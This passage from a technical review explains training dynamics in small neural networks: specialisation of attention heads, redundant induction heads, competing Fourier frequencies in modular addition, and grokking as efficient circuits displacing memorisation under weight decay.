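Yüksel and colleagues' main experiment has exactly as many heads as patterns, so by the end each head has learned a different pattern. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a task where heads can make the network's output worse. Every sequence has $L$ tokens, each a list of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a hidden signal, and the network has to output that token. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, in proportions that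 vary between sequences.

In this single-location model, each head is one vector $k_h$, and a token's score is its dot product with that vector. The network has no value matrices and averages the outputs of its $H$ heads, so any error in the output comes from the attention weights.

The heads again move together first. If the signal has a non-zero average direction, they all align with it quickly, after a number of examples roughly proportional to $D$. They separate only later, when they learn the directions in which the signal varies, starting with the direction of greatest variance. In a simulation with $D=10{,}000$, alignment with the average direction began around time 1 and specialisation around time 10.

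The wait comes from the same kind of exponential growth as Saad and Solla's plateau. With random starting weights of overall size $\eta$, the initial difference between heads is about $\eta/\sqrt D$. If it grows as $e^{ct}$, it becomes noticeable after about

$$t\approx\frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{\sqrt D}{\eta}$$

Gradient flow alone can't separate fully unspecialised heads, so the initial difference has to come from the starting weights or from SGD's updates.

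Attention heads can change which signal direction they learn during training. With eight heads and two directions, the heads sometimes split unevenly at first, but some later switched directions, which left equal numbers on each and lowered the loss. Ordinary softmax heads also tended to learn combinations of directions, such as "first plus second" and "first minus second", instead of one direction each. Heads can therefore become different from one another without becoming easy to interpret.

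A head adds noise when it doesn't suit the current sequence. Suppose the signal can be positive or negative and two heads point in opposite directions. On a positive sequence, the first head attends to the right token. The second gives that token a very low score, but its weights still have to add up to 1, so it attends to the noise tokens. Because the network averages the two heads, half its output is noise. More training can't remove this error, which is why Sagitova and colleagues call the added variance persistent.

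They compared ordinary softmax with two alternatives that allow a head to switch off. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head with only low scores produces almost no output:

$$a_{hs}=\frac{v\,e^{\chi_{hs}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_r e^{\chi_{hr}}}$$

Here $\chi_{hs}$ is head $h$'s score for token $s$, $b_h$ is a learned bias, and $v$ rescales the output to make up for inactive heads. Bayes-softmax, which the paper introduces, divides by the exponentiated scores of all the heads together, so a head with one very high score can make the other heads' contributions negligible.

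A small calculation with five tokens and two opposite heads illustrates the difference. The first head gives the right token a score of 6, the second gives it −6, and both give the other four tokens 0. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the network's average weights and the ideal ones (1 for the right token, 0 for the rest).

| Normalisation | Weight on the right token | Weight on each wrong token | Error |
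|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Softmax-1 ($e^{b_h}=40$, $v=2$) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bayes-softmax | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Sagitova and colleagues proved that ordinary softmax can't reach zero error when signals can appear with either sign, even if each head has its own learned output weight. A fixed weight can't help because the same head can be useless on one sequence and essential on another. Softmax-1 can approach zero error as the signal gets stronger, and Bayes-softmax can match the best possible predictor if it has one head for each possible signal. Both alternatives also beat ordinary softmax in experiments with handwritten digits hidden among patches of noise.

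However, this harm depends on the model. When part of the signal was constant, all the heads could point in roughly the right direction, and softmax performed about as well as softmax-1. According to the paper, surplus heads are also asymptotically harmless in related models of linear regression. A full transformer has value matrices and later layers that can filter out some of the noise, so the results don't show that surplus heads harm language models.

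### Eight induction heads for one job

An induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and copying what came after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the example ABCAB, where the next token should be C. A previous-token head in an earlier layer first writes each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to C and copies it to the output. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that the term "induction head" also has a behavioural definition, which is not equivalent to this mechanistic one.

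In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers, with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks, on a task that requires an induction head. Each sequence has two labelled handwritten characters, followed by one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A". The network has to give the matching label, here 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorising them doesn't help.

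For a while the model guessed between the two labels in the sequence, with 50% accuracy. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%, and all eight heads in the second layer showed at least some induction behaviour. Head 3 developed first and became the strongest.

Switching off any one of the other seven heads had almost no effect, but switching heads off one at a time can hide redundancy. Accuracy was about 98% both with only head 3 active and with only head 3 switched off, so the weaker heads together could almost fully replace it. The previous-token heads in the first layer were also redundant, and several of them could provide input to the same induction head. As in Chinchilla 7B, this redundancy arose without dropout.

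Singh and colleagues used a second method, clamping, to find out why the heads appear so suddenly. Clamping fixes part of a computation at its ideal result throughout training, so researchers can see how the rest develops. The team found three parts that have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching it to the current one, and copying the label. When they clamped two of these, the third developed smoothly, with a much shorter plateau or none. In their toy model, the output is the product of three such parts, so each part learns slowly until the others have grown, as the layers of a deep linear network do.

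This explains the sudden rise, but not why eight heads learn the same job. One idea is that later heads correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but the evidence is mixed. When the researchers gave the heads perfect attention, head 3 made relatively more mistakes when copying two of the labels, while two later heads made almost none on those labels. But on the 1,553 sequences that head 3 got wrong with its real attention, the other heads mostly did worse than usual, probably because those sequences were harder.

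### Does redundancy speed up learning?

Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone with nearly perfect final accuracy, but took longer than the full network, so the extra heads sped up learning but weren't needed to solve the task.

Part of that benefit could come from having eight chances at good starting weights. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, which fits the idea of a race between heads. But the full network learned faster than head 3 alone, so the extra heads provided more than a better chance of good starting weights. Head 3 paired with any one other head learned almost as fast as all eight. The race idea also doesn't predict the whole order in which the heads developed. Head 1 developed second in the full network but was the third slowest when trained alone.

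The other two papers don't measure how learning time changes when heads are removed, and the mathematics doesn't settle the question. In Yüksel and colleagues' equations, $H$ identical heads reduce the error $H$ times as fast at first. But each head needs only $1/H$ of the final value matrix, and a smaller value matrix makes the head's attention learn more slowly. Whether more heads speed up learning overall depends on which effect is larger.

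Similar heads receive similar gradients, so they learn similar things, whether or not that helps. The speed gain can't be the reason the duplicates form, because gradient descent updates the weights based on the current error, not on how long different arrangements would take to train. In these models, redundancy is probably a by-product of symmetry. It can speed up learning in some tasks and add error in others.

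Whether duplicate heads later diverge depends largely on whether the task has anything else for them to learn. In Yüksel and colleagues' task, training on the remaining error moves heads away from the first pattern. Singh and colleagues' task has only one main thing to learn, so once accuracy is near-perfect, little error remains to separate the heads. In the regression equations, extra heads would also stop changing once the prediction matched the target, even if several still shared a pattern.

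None of these papers tests its account in a full language model, though Yüksel and colleagues found similar stages in two-block transformers, with a less distinct first stage. The phases may be blurrier in larger models because natural language contains many patterns of similar strength, and the experiment with equal strengths suggests that a network may learn such patterns together. The symmetry also holds only within a layer, so it can't by itself explain why heads in different layers duplicate one another. In models with about a billion parameters, induction heads can also replace one another later in training, which the small-model theories don't address.

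## Which solution wins: competing frequencies in modular addition

For modular addition, unlike most tasks, researchers can list all the candidate solutions before training begins. They can then measure how strongly each one is present in the random starting weights and check which ones the trained network uses. Two groups have done this, and only a few candidates survived in one group's networks, while all of them survived in the other's.

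### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like counting on a clock face, where the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number $p$, the modulus. With $p=23$, 17 + 9 gives 3, because 26 is 3 more than 23. The network receives two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and must choose the right answer from $p$ options. There are only $p^2$ pairs, or 529 for $p=23$. Researchers usually choose a prime modulus.

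One way to solve the task is to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. The number $t$ goes at angle $2\pi kt/p$, where the frequency $k$ is how many times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … goes round the circle before repeating. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, the numbers are in their usual order. With $k=2$, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Every number still has its own place because 7 is prime, and adding angles still gives the right sum.

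Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give mirror images of the same circle, so there are $(p-1)/2$ different circles. That makes 3 for $p=7$, 11 for $p=23$ and 29 for $p=59$.

To choose an answer to $a+b$, the network can give every candidate $c$ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. For 3 + 5 with $p=7$, the right answer is 1, and the scores are:

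| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency gives the right answer the highest score, so each is a complete solution in principle. The highest-scoring wrong answers differ, however: they are 0 and 2 for frequency 1, and 4 and 5 for frequency 2. Adding the scores together therefore increases the right answer's lead, from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with two and 3.50 with all three. The lead from a single frequency also shrinks as the modulus grows, and for $p=59$ it is only 0.006. A network could make up for this with larger weights, but weight decay penalises them.

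Trained networks seem to work this way. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that networks trained with $p=31$ relied on a small set of frequencies. A trigonometric formula of this kind, fitted only on the training pairs, gave the right answer for every held-out pair.

Researchers have also described two ways for networks to combine the circles, the "Clock" and "Pizza" algorithms. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* argues that the networks used to draw this distinction implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. Frequency is therefore a safer way to tell solutions apart.

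### A few circles out of 29

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied which circles a network keeps. The default modulus was 59. Each number had an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values that started out random. The network joined the embeddings of the two inputs and passed them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. It trained on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5.

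A Fourier transform splits the embedding into its 29 circles. If $E_n$ is the embedding of the number $n$, the coefficient for frequency $k$ is

$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}e^{-2\pi ikn/p}E_n$$

and its squared length, $\lVert F_k\rVert^2$, is the signal of that frequency. A random embedding contains roughly similar amounts of every frequency. During training, most of the signals fell almost to zero, and only three to five stayed large. The numbers on the surviving frequencies settled into clean circles, while those on the dead frequencies collapsed towards the centre.

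The random embeddings already contained usable circles. When Ding and colleagues froze the embedding and trained only the hidden layers, test loss was much lower once the embedding had more than 59 dimensions. This is because reading one coordinate of a circle out of the embedding means solving 59 linear equations, one for each number, with one unknown for each dimension. With at least 59 dimensions, there is almost always an exact solution.

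With trainable embeddings, more circles survived as the embedding grew from 16 to 128 dimensions, so the wider networks ended training with more redundancy. A larger modulus also left more circles. Without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. Increasing weight decay gradually reduced the number of circles.

### What the starting weights predict

To find out whether the initial signal matters, Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the hidden layers' starting weights and the choice of training pairs. They then calculated the share of runs in which each frequency survived. The correlation between initial signal and this survival rate was 0.85.

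This correlation uses rates averaged over many runs, so it overstates how well the signal predicts any single run's outcome. Some frequencies with a large initial signal still disappeared during training. Ding and colleagues compare the strong initial circles to winning tickets because both exist before training.

Their perturbation experiments provide better evidence that a frequency's initial signal affects whether it survives. They took an initial embedding, strengthened or weakened one arbitrary frequency, and trained the network as usual. The frequency survived in nearly every run when its signal was well above average, but rarely when it was well below.

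In another experiment, they built initial embeddings in which only two frequencies had a substantial signal and the rest were almost zero. The stronger of the two always survived. The weaker one survived more often when its initial signal was closer to the stronger one's, but sometimes the network replaced it with a frequency that had started near zero.

Weight decay made all the signals shrink over the first few steps, and frequencies whose signals shrank less were also more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues tested whether starting closer to a perfect circle helps a frequency survive, but the result was inconclusive.

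They then trained a linear classifier to separate surviving frequencies from dead ones, using the initial signal and its change at step 4. It was 83.8% accurate. That sounds impressive, but most frequencies die, so a rule that always predicts death also does well:

| Survivors out of 29 | Accuracy of always predicting death |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89.7% |
| 4 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 82.8% |

At the default modulus, the classifier would beat the rule of always predicting death only if networks kept more than 4.7 circles on average. Ding and colleagues don't state how many surviving and dead frequencies were in the data. If they used equal numbers of each, the rule would score 50%, and the classifier's 83.8% would be a good result. They also don't mention testing the classifier on frequencies left out of its training. The 83.8% alone therefore isn't evidence that anyone can predict which frequencies survive.

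Accuracy is also a poor measure here because it can hide useful information. Suppose four of 29 frequencies survive, and a method picks four and gets two right. It misclassifies four frequencies, so its accuracy is 86.2%, the same as predicting that none survive. But it has found two of the four survivors, whereas four random picks would find about 0.6 on average. The share of survivors found would have been more informative.

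### Why circles need one another

The surviving circles also work together. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one, the network couldn't do the task. With two circles left, the test loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

Three frequencies are not a strict minimum. The researchers removed frequencies from the embedding before training. When they kept only the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run from the same embedding, the network reached a loss of about $10^{-7}$ with just those two and learned faster than the original. With one or two random frequencies, it had difficulty learning and ended up with at least three circles. Even when they kept only the strongest frequency, other frequencies grew back and the network finished with four circles.

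He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived a formula for a simpler network that suggests why one circle does badly. For the pair $a$, $b$, the contribution of a neuron with frequency $k$ is multiplied by

$$\cos^2\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}$$

This factor is close to zero when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. With $p=7$, the pair 3 and 0 has a factor of 0.05 at frequency 1, but 0.81 at frequency 2 and 0.39 at frequency 3. The factor is small for different pairs on different circles, so together the circles cover all the pairs.

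He and colleagues also measured the benefit of several frequencies directly, by building networks with 128 neurons and $p=23$ and keeping the size of the weights the same in each. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and about $3\times10^{-8}$ with eight. Ding and colleagues' network has a different structure, so blind spots may not be the only reason it needs several circles.

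Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the interactions between circles with equations. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey. These equations contain products of two populations. With 29 frequencies, letting every pair affect every frequency requires 12,615 coefficients for the products alone. The equations fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but errors built up quickly when Ding and colleagues used them to calculate a whole training run.

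Linear equations worked better:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j A_{ij}x_j+b_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal of frequency $i$. A negative $A_{ij}$ means that a strong circle $j$ holds back circle $i$, and a positive one means that it helps. Even a version with most coefficients set to zero followed the signals reasonably well. The researchers fitted only the first 1,000 steps, because after that the loss hardly changed the embedding and most of the change came from weight decay.

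These coefficients are weak evidence that particular circles compete or cooperate, because quite different sets of coefficients can fit many signals that fall smoothly at the same time. A stronger test would be to change one circle during training and check whether the others change as the equations predict, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

### The race inside one neuron

He and colleagues studied a network with a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and $p=23$. Neuron $m$ has one input weight $\theta_m[x]$ for each number and one output weight $\xi_m[j]$ for each possible answer. The score for answer $j$ is

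$$f(x,y)[j]=\sum_{m=1}^{512}\xi_m[j]\;\sigma\big(\theta_m[x]+\theta_m[y]\big)$$

In the main experiments, the network trained on all 529 pairs. He and colleagues add in an online walkthrough of the paper that these runs had no weight decay.

Every neuron's weights start as a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. By the end of training, they form a nearly perfect cosine wave at one frequency. For a neuron with frequency $k$,

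$$\theta_m[j]=\alpha\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}j+\phi\right),\qquad \xi_m[j]=\beta\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}j+\psi\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the magnitudes of the two waves, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are their phases, or sideways shifts. In the trained network, the output phase was always twice the input phase.

A quadratic activation, $\sigma(z)=z^2$, shows where this doubling comes from. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces a wave that depends on $x+y$, with shift $2\phi$. The output weights best support the right answer when their shift, $\psi$, is also $2\phi$. The misalignment $D=2\phi-\psi$ measures how far a frequency is from this ideal.

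To explain why only one frequency remains, He and colleagues analysed gradient flow with this quadratic activation. They assumed that the network trains on all the pairs and that its weights start very small. The network then gives every answer almost the same probability, so the error barely changes at first. Under these conditions, each frequency in each neuron grows independently:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad\frac{dD}{dt}\approx-p\left(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

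Alignment and magnitude growth speed each other up. In the third equation, the misalignment moves towards zero, and does so faster when the magnitudes are larger. In the first two, the magnitudes grow fastest when the misalignment is zero. If the misalignment is more than 90°, the magnitudes shrink until it falls below 90°.

The effect is easy to see in a numerical example. Suppose one neuron contains four frequencies with equal magnitudes in both layers but different misalignments. By the time the best-aligned frequency has grown 50-fold, the equations give:

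| Misalignment at the start | Growth of output magnitude |
|---|---|
| 30° | 50 times |
| 60° | 10 times |
| 90° | 4 times |
| 120° | 1.9 times |

The gap becomes so large because a stronger frequency also grows at a higher percentage rate, as in the race between pathways with three layers of weights. Those pathways share one error signal, however, whereas the frequencies don't affect one another in this early stage. The losing frequencies also grow, but more slowly.

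He and colleagues prove that when all the magnitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate its neuron, with a probability that approaches 1 as $p$ grows. This doesn't require gradient noise either.

A larger starting magnitude can make up for worse alignment, because in these equations the time a frequency needs to take off is inversely proportional to its starting magnitude. At equal magnitudes, a frequency that starts at 60° takes only about 6% longer than one that starts at 30°, so it can catch up by starting 6% larger in both layers. A frequency that starts at 90° needs to be only about 21% larger to match one that starts at 0°. Random starting weights usually produce bigger differences than that, so initial magnitude probably decides which frequency wins more often than phase does. This would fit the importance of the initial signal in Ding and colleagues'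 networks.

### How the neurons divide up the frequencies

Each neuron kept only one frequency, but the network kept all 11. Each frequency had roughly the same number of neurons, and the phases within each group were spread evenly around the circle. The neurons' magnitudes were also similar, so no neuron dominated the output.

In their walkthrough, He and colleagues say that this balance emerges because it minimises noise in the network's answer. Their equations suggest a simpler reason. When the weights are small, the frequencies compete separately within each neuron, and the neuron's random starting weights determine which one wins. The neurons are therefore spread across the frequencies by chance. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency gets about 47 neurons on average, and the chance that any frequency gets none is negligible. With only 20 neurons, one or two frequencies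 would typically be missing. The phases are random for the same reason.

The balance is still useful. With a quadratic activation, a neuron's contribution to the score of answer $j$ is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\frac{\pi k(x-y)}{p}\left[\cos\frac{2\pi k(x+y-j)}{p}+\text{terms that depend on }\phi\right]$$

The cosine inside the bracket peaks at the right answer. The terms that depend on $\phi$ can favour wrong answers, but they cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spread phases. He et al. call this majority voting.

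Some noise remains even with perfect balance, because the factor in front of the bracket doesn't depend on $\phi$. Adding up all the frequencies gives a peak at $x+y$ and two smaller ones at $2x$ and $2y$, which rise half as far above the other answers. For 17 + 9 with $p=23$, the largest peak is at 3, and the smaller ones are at 11 and 18. The network therefore still answers correctly, and larger weights increase the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

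### From the quadratic theory to ReLU

He and colleagues have good evidence that the quadratic formula describes what a trained ReLU network computes. They replaced ReLU with other functions after training, without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $z^2$ or $|z|$, but dropped to about 4%, the level of random guessing, with $z$ or $z^3$. ReLU equals $z/2 + |z|/2$, and the even spread of phases cancels the $z$ part, leaving the $|z|$ part.

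Training with a quadratic activation was often unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. This competition between neurons appears only after the stage in which they grow independently. In the ReLU experiments, the neurons ended up with similar magnitudes.

The theory for ReLU is also less complete. In one experiment, every ReLU neuron started with a single frequency and mostly kept it, but developed small components at multiples of that frequency, such as 3 and 5 for a neuron that started at 1. He et al. calculate that the component at the $r$th multiple is proportional to $1/r^2$. This calculation starts from a neuron that already has one frequency, so it doesn't prove that ReLU neurons select one from a random mixture; the evidence for that is experimental.

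A ReLU neuron trained alone doesn't always select one frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) constructs a neuron that is active for only one input pair and whose output weights count against the right answer. Training lowers its activity until it switches off permanently. All its frequencies are then equally strong, each with 1/11 of the total if $p=23$. Memana also shows, in an appendix first drafted by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, that a neuron can stay active and memorise a single sum.

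Both outcomes have a probability above zero when training starts from ordinary random weights, but the proofs don't show that they are common. The proofs also concern only one neuron, which can't learn the whole task. They don't contradict He and colleagues' experiments with 512 neurons, but they rule out a general law that training forces every ReLU neuron onto one frequency.

### Competition within neurons and across the network

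The two groups measured different things:

| | Ding and colleagues | He and colleagues, main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | Circles in an embedding that the whole network shares | Frequencies within one neuron |
| Possible frequencies | 29 | 11 |
| What remains | 3–5 across the network | One per neuron, all 11 across the network |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | None |
| Training data | 80% of pairs | All pairs |
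| Predictors of survival | Initial signal and its early change | Initial magnitude and phase misalignment |

A frequency can therefore survive in the network even if it loses in most neurons, as long as it wins in some. In He and colleagues' network, each frequency loses in about ten of every 11 neurons. The network as a whole keeps its full set of solutions even as its neurons specialise.

Other studies of wide networks with one hidden layer report the same combination. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which covers a generalised form of modular addition, one frequency survived in each neuron, and the surviving frequencies were spread evenly over all the possible ones. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that a network with 2,944 neurons covered every frequency when it added four numbers with $p=47$.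 The paper also derives a width sufficient for full coverage, which for two numbers and $p=23$ is 88 neurons, well below the 512 that He and colleagues used.

Weight decay is a likely reason why Ding and colleagues' networks lost most of their frequencies, since all the frequencies survived when they trained without it. In separate runs on incomplete data, He and colleagues did use weight decay, and it removed leftover frequencies from individual neurons during the later stages of grokking. But a neuron can lose its leftover frequencies without the network losing any, so those runs don't show whether weight decay would reduce the 11 frequencies to a few. The two groups' networks also differ in width and in whether the neurons share an embedding, and either difference could affect how many frequencies remain.

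## Why efficient circuits displace memorised answers

The networks that Ding and colleagues trained without weight decay failed to generalise, possibly because they never replaced a memorised solution with a more efficient one. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but gets unseen ones right only much later, after this replacement. Weight decay often drives the replacement, although networks can also grok without it.

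### Two solutions in one network

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the 9,409 pairs. Every step used the whole training set, so there was no gradient noise. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while accuracy on the other pairs was still close to chance. Accuracy on those pairs jumped to 100% only after about ten times as many steps.

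A common explanation is that the network contains a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit, which computes sums. An invented example shows how the balance between them could shift without changing the training loss. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the generalising circuit adds 5 to the right answer's score and the memorising circuit adds 8 to a wrong answer's, so the network gets the pair wrong. If training changes these strengths to 7 and 6, the network gets it right. On a training pair, both circuits add to the right answer's score, which is 13 before and after the change. Since both mixtures give the same training loss, weight decay can favour the one with smaller weights.

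### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, observed an efficient circuit displacing memorised answers on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network has to discover. If those positions hold 1, −1 and −1, the answer is 1, whatever the other 37 numbers are. The network had 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons and trained on 1,000 random examples, using SGD with weight decay.

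To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers removed neurons in order of their incoming weights, smallest first, and kept the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the full network. This set was large while the network fitted only its training examples, then shrank by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final sets had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

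Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three numbers its own neuron. Merrill and colleagues also construct a solution with six, and suspect that the trained networks use variants of these solutions. A four-neuron solution exists, but none of the five runs produced it, so training didn't minimise the number of neurons.

The researchers then traced the weight norms of the final neurons back through training. A norm measures the overall size of a set of weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. Until shortly before the transition, the neurons that later formed the sparse subnetwork had about the same average norm as the rest. Their norms then grew rapidly. The norms of the neurons that had been most active during memorisation grew slightly before the transition, and those neurons then became inactive.

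Part of this pattern follows from the method. The researchers chose the final subnetwork by the size of its weights, so its neurons were bound to have large norms at the end. The timing is more informative. The norms began growing just before test accuracy rose, and at that transition the sparse subnetwork alone came to match the full network's predictions. The remaining neurons became worse at matching them. Merrill and colleagues think the norm growth probably caused the sparse subnetwork to take over, but the curves alone can't establish that.

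"Memorising" also only loosely describes the dense network. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition and division. Before grokking, accuracy on unseen problems was near zero for division but well above chance for addition. The accuracy on addition matched the share of test problems that a network could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer in the training set. The early network had probably learned that $a+b=b+a$, which is already a form of generalisation.

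### The new circuit forms before the jump

A sudden rise in test accuracy doesn't mean that the circuit behind it forms suddenly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, first worked out how a small transformer does modular addition after grokking, by adding angles on circles. They then used this knowledge to measure how much of the mechanism was present earlier in training. They found three phases:

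1. Memorisation, in which the network fits the training examples.
2. Circuit formation, in which the generalising mechanism gradually gets stronger.
3. Clean-up, in which the memorising components disappear.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied two such progress measures to a wider family of tasks called group operations. Restricted loss tracks the generalising circuit alone, and excluded loss tracks memorisation. Excluded loss fell during memorisation, then rose as the network relied less on stored answers. Restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of circuit formation, but test performance jumped only during clean-up. The network performs well on test data only once the generalising circuit works and the memorising one stops interfering.

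*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers must therefore understand the circuit before they can use the measures to show that it formed gradually.

### What makes a circuit efficient

None of this explains why the generalising circuit wins. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it produces larger outputs for the same weight norm, which they call efficiency. Training minimises

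$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L$ and $\theta$ are again the training loss and the weights, and $\lambda$ is now the strength of weight decay. With the usual loss for classification, $L$ keeps falling as the right answer's score rises, even when accuracy is already 100%. The gradient of $L$ therefore keeps enlarging the weights, and weight decay keeps shrinking them. An efficient circuit gains more score for the same norm, so the two forces balance at a greater strength.

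In this account, grokking needs a circuit that generalises, is more efficient than memorisation and is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues used a simple simulation to test whether these conditions suffice. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits, and training adjusted only their strengths. With all three conditions in place, the test loss fell long after the training loss. When the generalising table was less efficient, its strength never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell from the start. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but the researchers built the conditions in by hand.

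Whether the less efficient circuit disappears or only shrinks depends on depth. In a ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. A circuit with norm $P$ at strength 1 therefore has norm $w^{1/\kappa}P$ at strength $w$. If a generalising circuit and a memorising one share a total strength of 1, weight decay penalises them in proportion to

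$$P_G^2\,w^{2/\kappa}+P_M^2\,(1-w)^{2/\kappa}$$

Suppose the memorising circuit has twice the norm of the generalising circuit at equal strength. With one layer, the mixture with the lowest weight-decay penalty is 80% generalising and 20% memorising. With two or more layers, the generalising circuit alone has the lowest penalty.

The same formula bears on redundancy. Two exact copies of a circuit are equally efficient, so the penalty depends only on how they divide the work:

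| Layers of weights | One copy does everything | Two copies do half each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

In a network with one hidden layer, and so two layers of weights, the weight decay penalty is the same for one copy of a circuit as for two. Weight decay can remove an inefficient circuit from such a network, but it creates no pressure to remove exact duplicates. In this simplified model, the penalty in deeper networks is lower for a single copy.

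### The critical dataset size

A generalising circuit is not always the more efficient one. If it computes sums correctly, it already has the right answer for any new training pair, so its cost stays the same as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store every new pair. In an invented example, suppose the general circuit costs 40 units and memorisation costs 0.4 units per example:

| Training examples | Cost of generalising | Cost of memorising |
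|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | 40 | 80 |

The two weight decay penalties are equal at 100 examples, a point Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay would double both penalties, so they would still be equal at 100. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

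Researchers tested the theory mainly on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs. To measure memorisation on its own, they gave the training pairs random answers, so there was no rule to learn. For generalisation, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the output's size came from the trigonometric solution. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size under memorisation but not under generalisation. It also varied considerably between random starts, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than generalising ones.

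In the most striking test, the researchers took a network that had trained on every pair and got them all right, then continued training it on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which the paper calls ungrokking. As predicted, the final accuracy was almost the same across different strengths of weight decay. Several other tasks gave similar results, so the effect is probably not specific to modular addition.

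This is the best evidence for efficiency. The general solution already gave the right answer for every example in the smaller dataset, so forgetting in order to fit new data can't explain the change. Repeating the experiment without weight decay would be a sharper test, because the theory would not predict that the network reverts in that case.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient and might coexist. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs, using 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. At least six runs ended with a delayed rise to middling test accuracy, 83% in one example. Many others had middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. This result was possible under the theory but not required by it, and six runs are few, so it adds less support than the reversion does.

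### What weight decay removes, stage by stage

He and colleagues examined grokking inside their network of 512 ReLU neurons by training it on 75% of the 529 pairs for $p=23$, with a weight decay of 2.0. They divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Weight norm | What weight decay removes | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Grows quickly | Little, since the training loss dominates | Rises to about 70% |
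| Fast clean-up | Still grows | Weaker frequencies within each neuron | Approaches 100% |
| Slow clean-up | Shrinks | Remaining traces of those frequencies | Creeps towards 100% |

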